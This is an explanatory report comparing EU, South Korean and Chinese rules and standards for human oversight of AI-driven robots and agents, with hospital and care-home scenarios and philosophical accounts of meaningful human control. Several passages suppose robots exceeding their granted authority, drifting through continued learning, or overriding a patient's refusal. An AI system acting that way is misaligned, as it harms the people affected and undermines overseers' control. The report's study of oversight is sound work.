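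The European Commission must now add requirements for high-risk AI to the Machinery Regulation through delegated acts, which are detailed rules that lawmakers have empowered it to adopt. These acts must apply by 2 August 2028 and reflect the relevant requirements in the section of the AI Act that contains Article 14. They must also reflect four other articles, on quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and serious incidents, but Article 26 is not one of them.

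A robot maker will therefore probably have to design for a competent overseer, while no equivalent text requires the factory to provide one. The gap may be narrower in practice, because general workplace-safety law already makes employers train workers on the equipment they use. But that law protects workers, and a hospital robot also moves among patients and visitors. Training also doesn't give anyone the authority to overrule an AI system. The Commission could ask manufacturers to specify the overseer's competence in their instructions, but that would not impose a duty on the deployer.

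*Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), by the French occupational-risk organisation EUROGIP, notes that lawmakers meant to reorganise the obligations, not abolish them, and that the result will depend on what the delegated acts contain. Until those acts are adopted, makers have the Machinery Regulation's own rules on supervisors and self-evolving behaviour, which apply from 20 January 2027.

The table shows where four typical robots would probably fall, assuming that the first two need an outside assessment.

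| Robot | Route | Design for oversight (Article 14) | Competent staff (Article 26) | From |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factory or warehouse robot whose AI detects people | Machinery Regulation | Through delegated acts | No equivalent required | By 2 August 2028 |
| Surgical robot with an AI safety component | Medical-device law | Directly, unless the Commission limits it | Directly | 2 August 2028 |
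| Shop robot that reads customers' emotions | High-risk use | Directly | Directly | 2 December 2027 |
| Delivery vehicle that uses AI only to choose efficient routes | Probably none | No | No | – |

Medical-device law stays in Section A, so both duties still apply to the surgical robot. The Commission may limit some AI Act requirements, including Article 14 but not Article 26, where a Section A product law already gives people at least equal protection. It has until 2 August 2027 to specify those cases.

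The case of the delivery vehicle in the last row depends on a new definition of "safety component". The European Union now counts a component as a safety component if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. Software that only improves efficiency, automation or convenience does not have a safety purpose, but a people-detecting vision system clearly does. The hard case is a learned controller that drives the robot while a conventional monitor blocks its dangerous commands. The controller's purpose is to do the robot's job, so only the failure part of the definition could cover it. A maker would argue that the controller's failure endangers nobody as long as the monitor works, and a regulator could reply that the monitor is there because the controller is dangerous.

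Some medical robots will still be exempt from the new duties after the 2028 date. If a maker lawfully sells one unit of a high-risk model before then, it can keep selling identical units without meeting those duties, provided the design does not change significantly. A hospital could therefore buy a new robot in 2030 that never had to meet Article 14. Retraining a learned controller would end the exemption if it counts as a significant design change. Systems intended for public authorities have a separate deadline of 2 August 2030, which may cover those in some public hospitals.

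The Omnibus also weakened the Act's general duty on staff training. Organisations that provide or use AI must now support their staff's "AI literacy", but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. On a literal reading, even this duty does not apply to high-risk AI in machinery, because the article that contains it is not among those that still apply there. A factory whose robot relies on AI to avoid hitting people would then have no duty under the AI Act to support its staff's AI literacy, although an office that uses a chatbot would.

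### South Korea's shorter duty

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, requires businesses that supply "high-impact" AI to arrange for people to manage and supervise it. They also have duties on risk management, explanation and user protection. High-impact AI means systems that could seriously affect life, physical safety or basic rights in certain fields. These include healthcare, medical devices and transport, but the Act does not list manufacturing.

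The Act has no equivalent of Article 14's list of abilities, so a Korean company has more freedom to decide what supervision involves. It also distinguishes businesses that develop AI or offer AI products and services from users who receive them. A hospital that buys a delivery robot for its own wards would probably be a user, so the supervision duty would fall on the supplier. Under Article 26, by contrast, the hospital would have to provide the competent person itself. The Korean approach may suit a robot that its maker supervises remotely as a service, but is less suitable when the people nearest the robot work for someone else.

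### Taking control and giving it back

An overseer can use her authority only if the machine can be controlled. TS 8200 calls this property controllability and sets two conditions for it. The system must present its state well enough for a controller to direct it, and it must accept and carry out the controller's instructions. A robot that obeys every command but shows a frozen camera image fails the first condition, and one that still displays its position accurately after losing its command radio link fails the second.

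ISO/IEC treat controllability as a technical prerequisite of human oversight. A "controller" under TS 8200 can be a person or another external agent, including software. A fleet of robots run entirely by software could therefore be fully controllable without any human control.

People exercise control through control points, such as a switch, a joystick or a software command. The control points available for a particular purpose make up the span of control. A nurse may have only a stop button, while a remote supervisor can also change the route and speed. When control passes between them, one person releases a set of control points and the other takes them over, sometimes with a confirmation. The handover itself gives the robot no new instruction.

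Handing over control of a robot can leave no one in charge of it. Suppose a supervisor steers a robot away from a bed and releases the controls, assuming that the nurse has taken over. The nurse, who has seen the robot move by itself all week, assumes that the supervisor is still steering. A designer can prevent this by making the robot stand still until the next controller confirms that she has taken over. Returning control to the robot's own software needs the same care, because the software may resume a plan it made before someone moved the furniture.

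Taking over also uses resources, which under TS 8200 include time, space and energy. If a supervisor needs ten seconds to open the right video feed and understand the scene, a robot moving at one metre per second travels ten metres before she can act. Designers can avoid this by having the robot slow down or stop when it requests help, but that works only if the robot can detect that it needs help.

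The specification also separates doing the job from being safe. A robot standing in an empty corridor with an undelivered blood sample has failed at its job but may be safe, while one that delivers on time may have passed dangerously close to a patient on crutches. TS 8200 classes any uncertain state as unsafe, so a supervisor who cannot see whether someone is behind a robot should not reverse it. It also warns that people cannot always undo a command's effects on the surroundings, which is a particular concern in manufacturing.

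### A delivery robot on the night shift

A hospital might use six delivery robots, wheeled cabinets that carry medicines and samples between the pharmacy, the laboratory and the wards at one metre per second. A learned vision system helps each robot recognise people, and a conventional laser scanner triggers a protective stop if anything comes too close. If the vision system is a safety component and the robot needs an outside assessment, the delegated acts should bring the vision system under requirements like those in Article 14.

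The hospital names the logistics supervisor on duty as the overseer. She sits in a control room, has practised on the robots, and may take any of them out of service without asking the pharmacy. Nurses can press a stop button on the cabinet. Article 14's abilities would then look something like this:

| Ability | What the supervisor sees | What she can do |
|---|---|---|
| Understand and monitor | Position, speed, load, battery and sensor faults, with a plain list of places the robot may not enter | Investigate a fault or send a technician |
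| Stay aware of automation bias | Past cases in which the robot reported a clear path and was wrong | Check the video before accepting a "clear" message |
| Interpret the output | The planned route and the reason for a stop | Tell a blocked lift from a person on the floor |
| Disregard or override | The next delivery and possible alternatives | Cancel it, change the route, or ask a porter to carry the medicine |
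| Intervene or stop | Live video and the state of the radio link | Stop the robot, or steer it slowly to a safe place |

At three in the morning, a patient wrapped in a blanket sits down on the corridor floor. The vision system misclassifies him as a laundry bag and plans a route close beside him. Because its confidence is high, it sends no alert. The supervisor looks at each of her six video feeds for five seconds in turn, so every robot goes unwatched for 25 seconds at a time, during which it can travel 25 metres. She may be looking at the right feed, but a safe design cannot count on that, so the laser scanner has to stop the robot.

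The supervisor's work starts after that, when the robot reports an obstacle and proposes to squeeze past the laundry bag. She sees a hand in the video, refuses the new route and calls the ward. Once the nurse has checked the patient and confirmed that the corridor is clear, the supervisor releases the robot. The next morning she finds two similar stops in the log and takes the route out of use until the provider has investigated. The scanner and the vision system could not have done that, because neither can detect that it is repeating a mistake.

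This arrangement has weak points that the table does not show. If the radio link fails, the supervisor can neither see the robot nor stop it, so the robot must stop by itself. The nurse can still press the button, but she may not know whether a robot that has stopped in front of a lift should stay there. Stopping can also cause harm if the cabinet blocks the way to an emergency. If the robot has already delivered the wrong medicine, the supervisor can recall the cabinet, but this will not help someone who has already swallowed a tablet.

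A competent overseer is most useful for decisions that leave time to think, such as refusing a route, calling for help or taking a robot out of service. She adds little protection in the last second before a collision, however well the hospital has trained her.

### How anyone could show that it works

Europe's standards bodies are writing a standard on human oversight that could settle some of the questions the law leaves open. The draft, DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), is numbered prEN 18229-3. DIN, the German standards body, published it on 7 August 2026 and took comments until 7 October. It contains both requirements and guidance, but it is mainly for organisations that put AI systems on the market and is not specific to any industry. It may therefore help a robot maker design a control screen but not help a hospital decide how many people to employ.

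The draft could still matter a good deal for robots. Once the Commission lists a European standard in the EU's Official Journal, a company that follows it is legally presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers. The Omnibus extends this presumption to machinery, so robot makers may rely on the AI Act's standards until the Machinery Regulation has AI standards of its own.

The oversight standard may come out quickly. CEN and CENELEC (2025), the European standards organisations, decided to let delayed AI standards skip the final formal vote if the public enquiry is positive, and to address comments from the enquiry in the next version. If they do this for the oversight standard, its first edition could contain problems that reviewers have already pointed out.

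International guidance is also close. ISO/IEC 42105, *Guidance for human oversight of AI systems*, extends TS 8200 from controllability to human control and monitoring. ISO has listed it as under publication, meaning it is in final production steps that take up to seven weeks. It advises companies but sets no pass-or-fail criteria.

Researchers have begun to ask what would count as compliance with human oversight requirements. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes a range of possible tests, from simple checklists to expensive experiments that measure whether oversight is effective. It presents the oversight duty as a prime example of a rule that concerns people and organisations as much as technology.

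A checklist for the hospital would cover whether the robot has a stop button, whether the supervisor has a training certificate, and whether someone covers her breaks. An inspector could complete it in a morning. It is worth doing because it would identify problems like the one at the warehouse, where nobody on the night shift is allowed to stop a vehicle. But the hospital could meet every requirement on the list and still have a supervisor who misses most faults.

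The hospital could test its supervisors by staging faults during ordinary shifts and counting how many they handle correctly. To show with 95 per cent confidence that they handle at least 90 per cent of faults, they would need to handle 29 staged faults in a row, assuming that the trials are independent. To show with the same confidence that they handle at least 99 per cent, they would need to handle 299 in a row. A hospital could perhaps stage 29 faults over a few months, but the provider would probably have to run the 299 trials, using a simulator and many different operators.

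These figures also overstate the supervisors' usual performance if they know a test is under way, because people watch more closely when they expect a fault. The result applies only to the arrangement the hospital tested. If the hospital adds four robots, moves the control room or installs a retrained vision system, it can no longer assume its supervisors will do as well.

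## Final human authority in China's rules for robots and AI agents

Chinese regulators put more emphasis on who authorized a robot to make decisions than on tests of whether a supervisor can override it, such as handling 29 staged faults in a row. In their view, a machine may make many decisions itself, provided that people gave it that authority, can withdraw it, and are responsible for what the machine does with it.

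*《新一代人工智能伦理规范》发布* (2021), a notice from China's Ministry of Science and Technology (科技部), contains ethical norms under which people may halt an AI system at any time and always bear final responsibility for it. Under the ministry's later guidelines on driving automation, responsibility must be traceable to a person or a company even where the driving system counts as the responsible party, according to 經濟通's *科技部：應確保駕駛自動化系統能高度尊重生命*.

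Companies treat staff in a similar way. A buyer may spend up to a set sum without approval, needs a director's signature to spend more, and loses the authority if the director withdraws it. The Chinese rules place responsibility on people because a company cannot discipline a robot as it could a buyer who made a bad purchase.

### The guidelines for robot research

On 30 November 2026, China's science ministry published ethics guidelines for research and development on intelligent robots. The AI subcommittee of the national science ethics committee drafted them. According to IT之家, the guidelines have five principles. Robots should serve people's welfare, stay safe and controllable under human supervision, collect as little personal data as possible, and treat people fairly. People should also take responsibility, and others should be able to trace that responsibility when they fail.

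Human control comes mainly under the second principle. According to 温's *我国发布伦理指引规范智能机器人研发*, a report from the state news agency Xinhua, a robot must always be under effective human supervision, authorisation and control that lets people stop it. A warehouse vehicle with a manager's permission to run all night and a working stop button would still not meet this requirement if nobody was supervising it.

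Developers must also provide a way to intervene and a way to switch control between robot and person, so that people can pause, adjust or terminate what the robot is doing. For example, a nurse might pause a delivery robot to let a bed pass, then let it continue. She might adjust its route because a lift is out of order, or terminate the delivery because the patient has gone home. If the robot has only a button that cancels everything, she may hesitate to press it for a small problem.

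The guidelines make a robot's autonomy an important basis for grading its risk and deciding how strongly people must supervise it. This works as a first way of sorting robots, but a more autonomous robot isn't always more dangerous. A vacuum cleaner that chooses its own route through a flat is almost harmless, while a patient hoist that follows a fixed path can drop someone. Nobody can follow every decision of a highly autonomous robot, so supervising it more strongly means giving it narrower permissions, testing it more, or making it check with people more often.

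The guidelines hold people ultimately responsible for design, development and deployment. Organisations that develop a robot jointly, outsource part of the work or use another company's components must set out who is responsible for what. This matters for humanoids because the body, the learned controller and the cloud service may come from three different companies. Developers must also describe their results accurately and correct misleading claims. A hospital relies largely on the maker's claims when deciding how much authority to give a robot.

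### Robots that keep learning

A robot that keeps learning after its release can begin to act beyond the authority people gave it. The guidelines therefore direct developers to monitor how learning affects supervision and to keep the robot's behaviour within what people can supervise and interrupt. In addition to meeting the general requirements, such robots need a dedicated oversight mechanism. This mechanism must define which decisions the robot makes and which its supervisors make, and specify when a person must confirm an action, as Global Times also reported.

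The EU's Machinery Regulation confines a self-evolving machine to a defined task and movement space. The Chinese boundary applies to decisions, so it would cover some cases that the European one might miss. For example, a care robot could stay in its assigned room and move slowly, but still exceed its authority by deciding to hold a confused resident in her chair.

The placement of a confirmation point matters as much as having one. Before a robot takes a patient's weight to lift them out of bed, it should ask the nurse to confirm, because a refusal halfway through the lift would leave the patient suspended.

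Developers must reassess the risks after a major technical update, an added function, an increase in autonomy or a change in where people use the robot. They must also keep a record and, if necessary, repeat the ethics review. A hotel robot would need a new assessment if it were moved to a hospital ward or fitted with robotic arms.

Gradual learning is harder to catch. Suppose a care robot learns each week to approach a resident 1 per cent faster, because she seems to tolerate it. No weekly change is major, but after a year the robot approaches her 68 per cent faster than when assessors tested it. Developers can compare the robot with the assessed version rather than last week's, or fix a maximum speed that learning cannot alter. Machine-safety engineers would choose the fixed maximum.

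### Which decisions an AI agent may take

The clearest Chinese account of delegated authority is in a set of implementation opinions on AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks for a user and don't just answer questions. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, and two other government bodies published the opinions on 8 May 2026. Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents* (2026) translates and comments on them. The opinions are mostly about software, but their definition of an agent covers any intelligent system that perceives, remembers, decides, interacts and acts, which includes humanoid robots. The three bodies also expect agents to become part of the physical world.

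The sixth item sorts decisions into those that only the user may take, those that the agent may take once the user has authorised it, and those that the agent may take alone. Users keep the right to know about the agent's autonomous actions and the final say over them, and the agent must not exceed its authorisation. The item gives no examples. For robots the division might look like this:

| Decision | Home-care robot | Factory robot |
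|---|---|---|
| For the user only | Whether the robot may enter the bedroom at night | Whether to use the robot on a new production line |
| For the robot, once authorised | Helping the resident out of her chair | Handling a new type of part |
| For the robot alone | Choosing a path around the furniture | Adjusting its grip on a familiar part |

Sorting decisions this way lets an inspector ask who was entitled to make each one. It also raises the problem of who the user is. In a care home, the user might be the resident, the daughter who pays the bills, or the home itself, and they may disagree about the bedroom.

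Authorisation can also become a formality. A resident who agrees to every request on a setup screen has in a sense authorised everything, much as people accept terms and conditions they have not read.

Besides permission, the opinions call for rules and guardrails inside the agent, and for tools that detect and block rule-breaking behaviour and help people recover from it. For sensitive sectors and key industries, regulators are to decide where agents may operate and to use measures such as filing, testing and product recalls. For everyday entertainment and office work, self-assessment and rules set by platforms and industry should mostly be enough. The opinions also support mandatory standards in healthcare, transport, media and public security. They do not name manufacturing among these sectors, so a hospital robot may face binding rules on its agent software sooner than a factory robot.

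Several of these texts present loss of control as a risk to manage during deployment. In the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Q&A on the Implementation Opinions on Standardized Application and Innovative Development* (2026), an official named privacy leaks, unauthorised actions and loss of control over behaviour among the dangers of agents, and in the same answer cited the government's target of more than 70 per cent adoption of agents and similar products by 2027. China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, of September 2025, includes preventing loss of control among its principles. In May 2026 the national committee for cybersecurity standards added ethics guidelines for AI applications that emphasise human leadership over AI systems, according to the World Internet Conference (2026).

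Many Chinese experts think hard limits can prevent the worst cases. According to Geopolitechs, they argue that American scenarios of runaway agents assume unlimited resources and permissions, whereas in practice people can cap an agent's computing power and credit, restrict its access and shut it down. Robots have even more obvious limits, such as a locked door or an empty battery. A credit ceiling blocks an excessive payment before the agent makes it, but a shutdown helps only after someone has noticed that the robot is doing something wrong.

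### The plan for a mandatory humanoid standard

On 2 December 2026, two days after the robot guidelines came out, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) proposed a mandatory national standard on the ethical design of humanoids. Some press reports, including HeadTopics' *China Proposes First Mandatory Ethics Rules for Humanoid Robots*, described the proposal as draft rules. unwire.hk's *中國擬訂人形機械人倫理標準 限制過度情感陪伴* (2026) reports more exactly that MIIT was consulting on a plan to start developing the standard, and that no standard had been finalised. The comment period ran from 3 to 9 December.

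The plan covers nine mandatory standards and allows 18 months to write each, according to 72news.ru's *Китай решил запретить роботам вызывать у людей эмоциональную зависимость* (2026). If work starts promptly, the ethics standard could be ready around mid-2028, about when ISO expects to publish its own standard for robots that have to balance.

Besides its rules on emotional dependence, identification and intimate contact, the standard would limit "excessive" emotional companionship and let users switch off a robot's emotional mode with one touch. 周 and 张 (2026), in *我国拟制定标准规范人形机器人伦理设计要求*, add that the standard would set a framework for managing everyone from developers to recyclers. Humanoids would have to automatically protect privacy in intimate situations, encrypt biometric data and carry a unique code that nobody can alter.

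An inspector could check the code in a minute. The limit on companionship is much harder to write, because the drafters have to decide how much is excessive. Two hours of conversation a day might harm one user and benefit another. A ban on inducing dependence is somewhat easier to test, since it concerns what the robot does. For example, an inspector could say goodnight to the robot and see whether it pleads with her to stay.

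The one-touch switch applies the Chinese idea of authority to the user, who can withdraw what she granted without asking the maker. But the switch protects her only while she wants to use it. Users who have become dependent on the robot are the least likely to turn off its affection, so the ban has to protect them.

Nancy Dai, who studies human-AI interaction at City University of Hong Kong, singled out the rule on physical contact. According to HeadTopics, she said it covers an aspect of these interactions that people have so far rarely encountered in daily life, and she found it encouraging that regulators were considering such questions early.

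IT之家's *我国拟制定标准规范人形机器人伦理设计要求* reported that the eight companion standards include one on mechanical safety and one on electrical safety. Others cover chargers, sensitive data, and the recording systems and management of the robots, according to ABC Color. The standard on recording may matter most for human authority, because without a reliable record nobody can establish afterwards whether a robot acted alone, with permission or against an instruction.

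### Which texts are binding

Chinese authorities use similar language in policy plans, ethics guidelines, voluntary standards and mandatory rules, so a "must" in a press report may not be legally binding.

| Text | Status in early December 2026 | Main audience |
|---|---|---|
| Robot research guidelines | Guidance | Developers |
| AI agent opinions | Policy direction | Government departments and industry |
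| AI ethics-review measures | Trial rules, final since April 2026 | Companies, universities and other developers |
| Robot identity codes | Draft rules | Manufacturers |
| Humanoid ethics standard | Planned, mandatory once adopted | Everyone from developers to recyclers |
| Export licences for certain legged robots | Binding from 29 December | Exporters |

The robot guidelines are probably advisory. *《脑机接口研究伦理指引》发布* (刘, 2024) reported that the science ministry issued the same ethics subcommittee's guidelines on brain-computer interfaces for researchers' reference. On the day the robot guidelines appeared, China's commerce ministry and customs service announced the export licences in the table, which Global Times reported cover robots with possible military uses. Chinese authorities can therefore impose binding rules on robot makers quickly when they choose to.

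Advisory texts can still acquire force. The 2023 ethics review rules from the Ministry of Science and Technology (科技部), *科技伦理审查办法（试行）*, came with an instruction to carry them out. Article 4 requires organisations to set up a review committee if their AI research touches on ethically sensitive fields. MIIT and nine other departments have since issued measures specifically for AI, which Yao (2026), in *Guideline Released for Trustworthy AI*, describes as a pilot guideline. The earlier draft, MIIT's *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services*, requires organisations that create AI systems to form a review committee or hire one, according to the introduction to an English translation.

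The philosopher Dai Yibin explained in 戴 (2025), *人工智能时代的科技伦理*, that under the draft these committees would examine fairness, controllability, transparency, traceable responsibility and the qualifications of staff. Developers would keep logs so that people could trace a failure to the stage where it occurred and the person responsible. Such a committee could ask a robot developer how it had followed the November guidelines and withhold approval if the answer was poor, which would give the guidelines considerable influence even though they are not law.

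By citing a voluntary standard, an official rule can also make it binding in practice for the companies the rule covers, as IT之家's *工信部就机器人“身份证”暂行办法征求意见，全品类机器人“一机一码* (2026) explains. MIIT's draft rules on identity codes would make a standard binding in this way for robots of every kind, including industrial arms. By May 2026, an earlier scheme had given codes to more than 28,000 humanoids. The codes identify the robot and its maker, but tracing a decision to the person who authorised it would also require logs.

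More detail should come from technical standards. A draft plan that MIIT published in August calls for at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots by 2028, on matters from grading abilities to safety (周, 2026, *国家人形机器人产业标准体系建设指南将公开征求意*).

### A case for delegating, and some doubts

The best argument for this approach is that some work is safer without a person in it. A planning form for humanoid trials, the 北京市人民政府's *人形机器人与具身智能实景实训工作计划表（模板）*, gives the example of a factory that tests battery packs. Workers there risk an electric arc when they plug in and unplug connectors carrying several hundred volts. The factory makes many products in small batches, which ordinary automation handles badly. Under the proposed plan, ten humanoids would do the job unattended, taking at most 15 seconds for each operation and succeeding at least 99 per cent of the time.

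Making a worker approve every connection would lose most of the benefit. It makes more sense for the factory to authorise the whole task, keep people away from the voltage and decide in advance when the robot must call someone. At one operation every 15 seconds, a robot that succeeds 99 per cent of the time fails about once every 25 minutes. Most failures would probably be harmless misses, but the factory still has to decide whether the robot may try again or must wait for a technician, and whether the technician may approach while the power is on.

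Delegation also lets regulators adjust the rules as they learn what robots do in practice. Geopolitechs sums up the Chinese attitude to agents as "deploy first, govern along the way". If regulators wait until the rules are complete, the rules may be outdated by the time they are issued. But deploying first exposes people to robots while the rules are still incomplete, and with care robots these people may be frail residents who had little say in the decision.

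Much of the wording is too broad to settle a dispute. Developers must ensure "effective" supervision and "necessary" intervention, but neither 温 nor IT之家 reports a response time, a number of robots per supervisor or a scale of autonomy. Articles 14 and 26 of the EU's AI Act set no response time or staffing ratio either. In the translation that Sinocism published, the agent opinions promise a system with clear bottom lines and red lines but leave others to define them. Broad wording is defensible in a first text on a new technology, and the planned standards may supply the numbers, but until they do, most of the judgement is left to developers.

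The guidelines are also written for robot developers, although users make many of the decisions about control. A developer can build a good handover procedure, but only the care home can put a trained person in charge of it at night, as Article 26 would require for the systems it covers. The agent opinions give users rights, which helps a householder but does not oblige a care home to train anyone. The planned humanoid standard might help because it would also set out a framework for operators.

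The most serious doubt is that the state both promotes robots and regulates them. MIIT's guiding opinions on humanoids, *人形机器人创新发展指导意见* (中国政府网), called for mass production by 2025 and two or three companies with global influence. In January 2026 the ministry posted its *Implementation Opinions* (2026) on bringing AI into manufacturing. The State Council, China's cabinet, wants faster adoption of AI in nearly every industry between 2025 and 2035, and the current five-year plan counts robots among the strategic emerging industries, according to 商务部's *出口商品技术指南* (2026). MIIT is responsible for this growth and is now also planning rules that could slow it. If a strict limit on companionship made home robots less popular, the ministry would have to choose between growing the industry and keeping the limit.

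Three large manufacturers, UBTech, Unitree and AgiBot, are helping to draft the ethics standard, alongside public bodies and universities. Industry involvement is not unusual, since an industry body publishes the American standard for industrial robots, and it is useful because the engineers who build the machines know best how they fail. But a one-week consultation gives care workers, patients and families little chance at this stage to balance the manufacturers' influence.

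These people will also supply many of the confirmations that the rules call for. If a robot asks a night nurse to approve a lift and the patient falls, the log will record her name, the time and her approval, but possibly not that the robot had asked her thirty times that night or that an update the week before had changed how it lifts.

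## Control as responsibility, and the charge that overseers only take the blame

Some philosophers think human control requires that the robot respond to people's reasons and that somebody understand it well enough to answer for it, so a nurse's name in a log is not enough. Sceptics think people supervise automation so badly that a named overseer may protect only the organisation that chose the machine.

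### Tracking and tracing

The phrase "meaningful human control" became prominent in the debate about autonomous weapons. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) gave it a philosophical definition that also covers civilian machines. They argue that neither being present nor having a button is enough for control. Someone who presses a button whenever a light comes on helps to cause the outcome but has too little information and too few options to control it.

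Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven start from a theory of responsibility by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. On this theory, people are responsible for an action if the process that led to it responds to reasons and is their own. A powerful drug can stop the process from responding to reasons, and brainwashing can mean that the process is no longer the person's own. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat a robot as part of the process through which people act, and derive two necessary conditions for control.

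The tracking condition requires the system's behaviour to vary with the human moral reasons that matter in the circumstances, and with the facts that bear on them. The tracing condition requires that at least one person who designs, programs, operates or deploys the system be able to understand what it can do and what effects it may have. That person must also understand that others may rightly hold her to account for those effects.

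Suppose a care robot has begun to lift a patient from her bed when she says "stop". Her hip may hurt, she may be frightened, or she may not want to get up. Any of these is a relevant reason, since it is her body. A robot that carries on because it was set to move her to a chair fails the tracking condition, however smoothly it lifts. The nurse's approval a minute earlier doesn't change this, because the patient objected afterwards.

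A robot that halts whenever it detects the word "stop" does better but may still fail. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe an image classifier that distinguished wolves from huskies by looking for snow in the background. It usually gave the right answer, but it would have called a husky in the snow a wolf. Testers have to vary the situation to find out whether the robot tracks the patient's refusal or only a sound. The robot should also halt if she whispers, cries out, asks in another language or pushes the arm away, and it should ignore the word "stop" from the television.

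The definition deliberately leaves open whose reasons count. The patient wants to lie down, her physiotherapist wants her on her feet every day, and the care home wants everyone up by nine. A robot that overrode the patient to get her up by nine would track the home's reasons. It might still count as being under meaningful human control, because Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that a system can meet their conditions and pursue bad goals. They also say that a healthcare robot should respond more to a user's distress than a robot in a commercial setting should, which favours the patient.

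Tracing can fail without anyone meaning harm. The robot's engineers may know that its speech recognition misses one quiet voice in ten, but not feel responsible for the lift because they assume the home will always keep a nurse within reach. The nurse accepts that she will have to answer for the lift, but believes the robot always obeys the patient. As a result, no one both understands the robot and feels responsible for the lift. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven find the same gap between programmers who know a weapon's limits and commanders who overestimate it.

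Responsibility can also trace back to an earlier moment, as it does for a drunk driver who chose to drink. Users should therefore check before they start that a system will let them do what they ought to do, and designers should make that check practical. The nurse might spend two minutes at the start of her shift testing whether the empty robot stops when she tells it to in a quiet voice. Tracing responsibility is meant to prevent accidents as well as identify who is to blame.

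### Four properties for designers

*Meaningful human control* (Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues, 2021) proposes four properties intended to help engineers apply the two conditions. The table applies these properties to the lifting robot.

| Property | What it could mean for the lifting robot |
|---|---|
| An explicit statement of where the system can operate and where it morally ought to | It can lift anyone up to a set weight, but ought not to lift someone who refuses |
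| Compatible pictures of the task and of each other's limits | The nurse and the software agree on who is in control and whether the patient has consented |
| Ability and authority that match responsibility | The nurse who answers for the lift can see it, has time to react and may cancel it |
| Explicit links between the system's actions and human decisions | Records show who set the lifting speed, approved the last update and authorised this lift |

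Under the third property, a person's authority should not exceed her ability, and her responsibility should not exceed her authority. A night nurse may have full authority to refuse a lift but little ability to judge it from another room. The home should either give her a better view or hold her less responsible. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues say the people involved should not serve as scapegoats, so they agree with the sceptics on this point.

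The last property is stricter than the original tracing condition, as Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues acknowledge. One chief engineer in another country could satisfy the original condition by understanding the robot and accepting responsibility for it, even if the nurse at the bedside understood almost nothing. They want moral understanding from everyone whose decisions about design, deployment or use have moral implications. They also want investigators to be able to trace an outcome back to the decisions behind it.

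### Whether anyone can measure tracking

Critics say that meaningful human control is ill-defined, ignores the context of operation and gives designers little practical guidance. Tracking is the harder condition to check. An inspector can interview a nurse and read a log, but she can't measure whether a system responds to "relevant moral reasons". Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues concede much of this, accepting that people disagree about morals, that a system's moral limits will stay blurred, and that nobody can check those limits with a simple yes or no.

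Defenders have several replies. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require only a satisfactory response, and people can set a threshold for each purpose. Researchers have developed frameworks that quantify some of the factors affecting control of automated vehicles. Designers can also change the surroundings so that the machine meets fewer hard cases, for example by giving automated cars their own lanes. Similarly, a care home could let a robot lift a patient only while a nurse stands at the bed and holds down a switch.

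Part of tracking can be measured once people agree on what the robot should do. Testers could collect many ways patients refuse a lift, pick 59 at random and act them out. If the robot responded correctly to all 59, the testers could be 95 per cent confident that it would respond correctly to at least 95 per cent of the collection. They would learn nothing about refusals they hadn't collected, such as a patient with dementia going rigid. The test also wouldn't settle whether the robot should obey a confused patient who wants to stay in a wet bed. Tracking would therefore make a poor pass-or-fail test in law, though it's a good way for makers to decide which tests to run.

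### What automation leaves for people to do

The sceptics' case is much older than learned controllers. Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983) is about process plants, with some examples from aircraft. She observed that designers who think operators are unreliable automate whatever they can and leave people the tasks they could not work out how to automate. The operator then has to watch for faults and take over when one occurs.

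People are badly placed to do either. Physical skills fade without use, so a former expert who has spent years watching a machine may be a beginner again. She takes over when something unusual has gone wrong and the job demands more skill than normal. She also lacks an up-to-date picture of the plant. Operators who ran plants by hand sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes early to build that picture, but someone responding to an alarm has no time to do this.

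People also struggle to monitor automated systems. Bainbridge cited studies in which even motivated people could not keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where little happened. If a computer weighs more factors than a person can, and does so faster, nobody can check its decisions as it makes them. The operator can only judge whether the results look acceptable, which Bainbridge called "an impossible task" when the computer was installed because human judgement was not good enough.

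A nurse who has moved patients by hand for twenty years may see from the way a patient tenses that a lift is going wrong, but a successor who has only watched the robot may not. Bainbridge reported a similar concern that the first people to monitor automated plants were relying on skills their successors would never acquire. The problem gets worse as the machines improve, because supervisors get less practice. A supervisor whose robots need help twice a year needs more training than one whose robots need help twice an hour.

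Bainbridge wanted to keep human operators, and suggested a short spell of manual control in each shift, practice on simulators, and alarms for rare events. Failures that develop within seconds need a reliable automatic response. If engineers cannot provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she wrote, they should not build the process. Her paper draws on plants of the 1970s and early 1980s, so the case for applying it to robots depends partly on newer experiments on attention and reaction.

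### The moral crumple zone

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) examines several well-known accidents involving automated systems and their media coverage. It compares the human operator to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. According to a summary by EPIC, an organisation that promotes ethnography, the nearest operator in a complex automated system may absorb the moral and legal blame and so protect the technology. This can happen by accident or by intention.

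If the patient falls, the care home may retrain the nurse who approved the lift while the faulty software update stays in use at forty other homes. The Straits Times' *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI*, a column from the Financial Times, makes the general point that blaming the last person to decide may be unfair and may not produce the right structural remedies. It adds that an illusion of human control can be more dangerous than clearly having none. That is plausible for robots, since a home that knew nobody was really supervising its robot would have more reason to buy a slower one or keep people away from it.

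Elish chose accidents that had attracted attention, so her cases show how blame can move to an operator but not how often it does. Some operators do deserve blame. A supervisor who muted an alarm to watch a film, for example, is not a crumple zone, even if the machine was also badly designed.

### Green's review of oversight policies

In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2021) looked at whether official rules take these problems into account. He collected 41 policy documents from around the world. Of these, 23 were laws or bills, eight gave policy guidance, and ten concerned two controversial kinds of American risk assessment, used in criminal justice and child welfare. Twenty of the documents restricted decisions made solely by machines, 14 stressed human discretion, and seven called for "meaningful" human involvement.

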